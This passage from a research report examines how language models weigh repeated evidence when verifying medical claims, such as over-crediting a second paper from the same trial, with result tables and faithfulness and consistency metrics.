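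The group counts an over-credit when the model reports a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration. The group doesn't use the model's support score for this, because the second paper may contain new findings that reasonably strengthen the claim, even though they come from the same trial.

The planned analysis included three families about whether papers came from the same trial. GPT-5.5 chose the independent trial in all 30 recognition answers, but gave too much credit to the same-trial paper in all 15 aggregation answers. It correctly treated exact repeats and empty additions as adding nothing in all 45 answers across nine families, so it wasn't simply counting documents. It also ignored trials of the wrong patients or treatment stage, and registered conflicting results.

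The four smaller models are harder to assess. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern as GPT-5.5 in two of the three families, and its aggregation answers in the third broke the required format. Ministral-3-8B showed the pattern in one family. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B got 5 of 10 recognition answers right in each family, which is the score a model would get by always picking the same position.

Three families are a small sample, however consistent the answers are. The repeated calls use identical inputs, so they measure whether a model gives the same answer each time but don't provide 15 independent cases.

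### Planned tests and later ones

A tenth family in the original set, built around the statin trial WOSCOPS, combined shared trials with wrong patients and conflicting results. The group later added four more families, two of them only about shared trials, to test a prompt that tells the model to group papers by trial before combining them. It fixed these inputs before running the models. It designed further diagnostics only after finding the original error, so they deserve less weight.

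| Status | Test | Same-trial papers over-credited by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Three families about shared trials | 15 of 15 |
| Planned | WOSCOPS family | 4 of 5 |
| Follow-up | Two new families, ordinary prompt | 8 of 10 |
| Follow-up | Same families, told to group by trial | 0 of 10 |
| Secondary check | Same families, two orderings of the ordinary prompt | 16 of 20 |
| Added after the error | One original family, told the papers share a trial | 0 of 5 |
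| Added after the error | Same family, told the general rule | 0 of 5 |
| Added after the error | WOSCOPS family without the study-group label | 5 of 5 |
| Exploratory | Another family, told the general rule | 0 of 10 |

The grouping prompt eliminated GPT-5.5's error, and the model still credited the independent trial as corroboration in all ten answers. Qwen and Gemma over-credited the same-trial paper every time, with or without the prompt. We can't properly measure the error with the other two new families because their initial evidence already includes an independent trial, so reporting corroboration would be correct.

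The study-group label gives papers from the same trial the same code. Removing it tests whether the models recognise shared trials only because of that code. Without the label, GPT-5.5 still got all ten recognition answers right and over-credited the WOSCOPS paper in all five aggregation answers, up from four, so the label had evidently made little difference to it. Qwen's recognition score fell from 10 of 10 to 5 of 10, so it probably had relied on the label. Because the titles and trial identifiers remained in the input, the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 could recognise a shared trial from the text alone.

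The prompts may explain part of the gap between the two tasks. The recognition prompt defines independent evidence as evidence from a different study and excludes follow-up papers. The ordinary aggregation prompt has no such definition, so GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean support from another paper, which is a loose but understandable reading. It made no such errors when a prompt stated the rule. Qwen still over-credited the paper in all five answers when given the rule, so an unclear term can't be its only problem.

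### Repetition that changes the verdict

Over-crediting a paper doesn't necessarily change whether a model accepts the claim, but studies outside medicine show that repetition can change acceptance too. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two smaller models judged news claims about invented people. They accepted far more false claims when given three reports instead of one, and a note that the reports shared a source didn't reduce the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take the note into account.

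The same words can also influence a model more when they are split into several records. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words from one document either as a single record or as four. Across four small models, splitting the words raised the probability of the answer they supported, relative to the competing answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered the relative probability of the answer that text supported by 9 to 32 points.

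The simplest remedy is to count each source once, but this can discard real evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the correct answer for an artificial case in which three reports from one source agree and each report is right 65% of the time. How much the three reports should count depends on the correlation between their errors. The last column is calculated from the paper's weights, assuming the claim starts with a 50% probability of being true.

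| Correlation between errors | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Counting only the first report gives 65% in every row, which is right only for copies. When instructed to count this way, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 test cases with uncorrelated errors, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability. A later paper from the same clinical trial usually falls between a copy and a new trial. It may add years of follow-up, but any flaw in how the trial recruited its patients affects both papers.

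### Changing with the meaning, holding with the wording

The oncology study illustrates one requirement for a verifier, that its decision should change when the meaning of the evidence changes enough to alter the correct answer. The same-trial study illustrates another, that the decision should hold when only the quantity or wording of the evidence changes. *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, a competition on breast cancer trial reports that Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) organised, measured both kinds of behaviour by editing the claim:

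faithfulness = correct decisions that change when the claim's meaning reverses the label / all correct decisions tested this way

consistency = decisions that stay the same when only the wording changes / all decisions tested this way

If a claim says that a treatment lasts 14 days, changing the duration to "2 weeks" should not change the model's decision (consistency), but changing it to "an entire year" should reverse the decision (faithfulness). An entry using GPT-4 scored 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.78 for consistency. Both measures are necessary, because a model that accepts every claim has perfect consistency, and one that accepts only sentences it has memorised can have high faithfulness.

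The same measures work when the evaluator edits the evidence instead. For the erenumab claim, the correct responses to edited versions of the main STRIVE report would be as follows.

| Change to the evidence | Decision on the claim | Independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the result | changes | 1 |
| Reword it with the same meaning | stays the same | 1 |
| Add a copy | stays the same | 1 |
| Add the later STRIVE paper | may become firmer if the paper has new, relevant findings | 1 |
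| Add the ARISE report | may become firmer | 2 |
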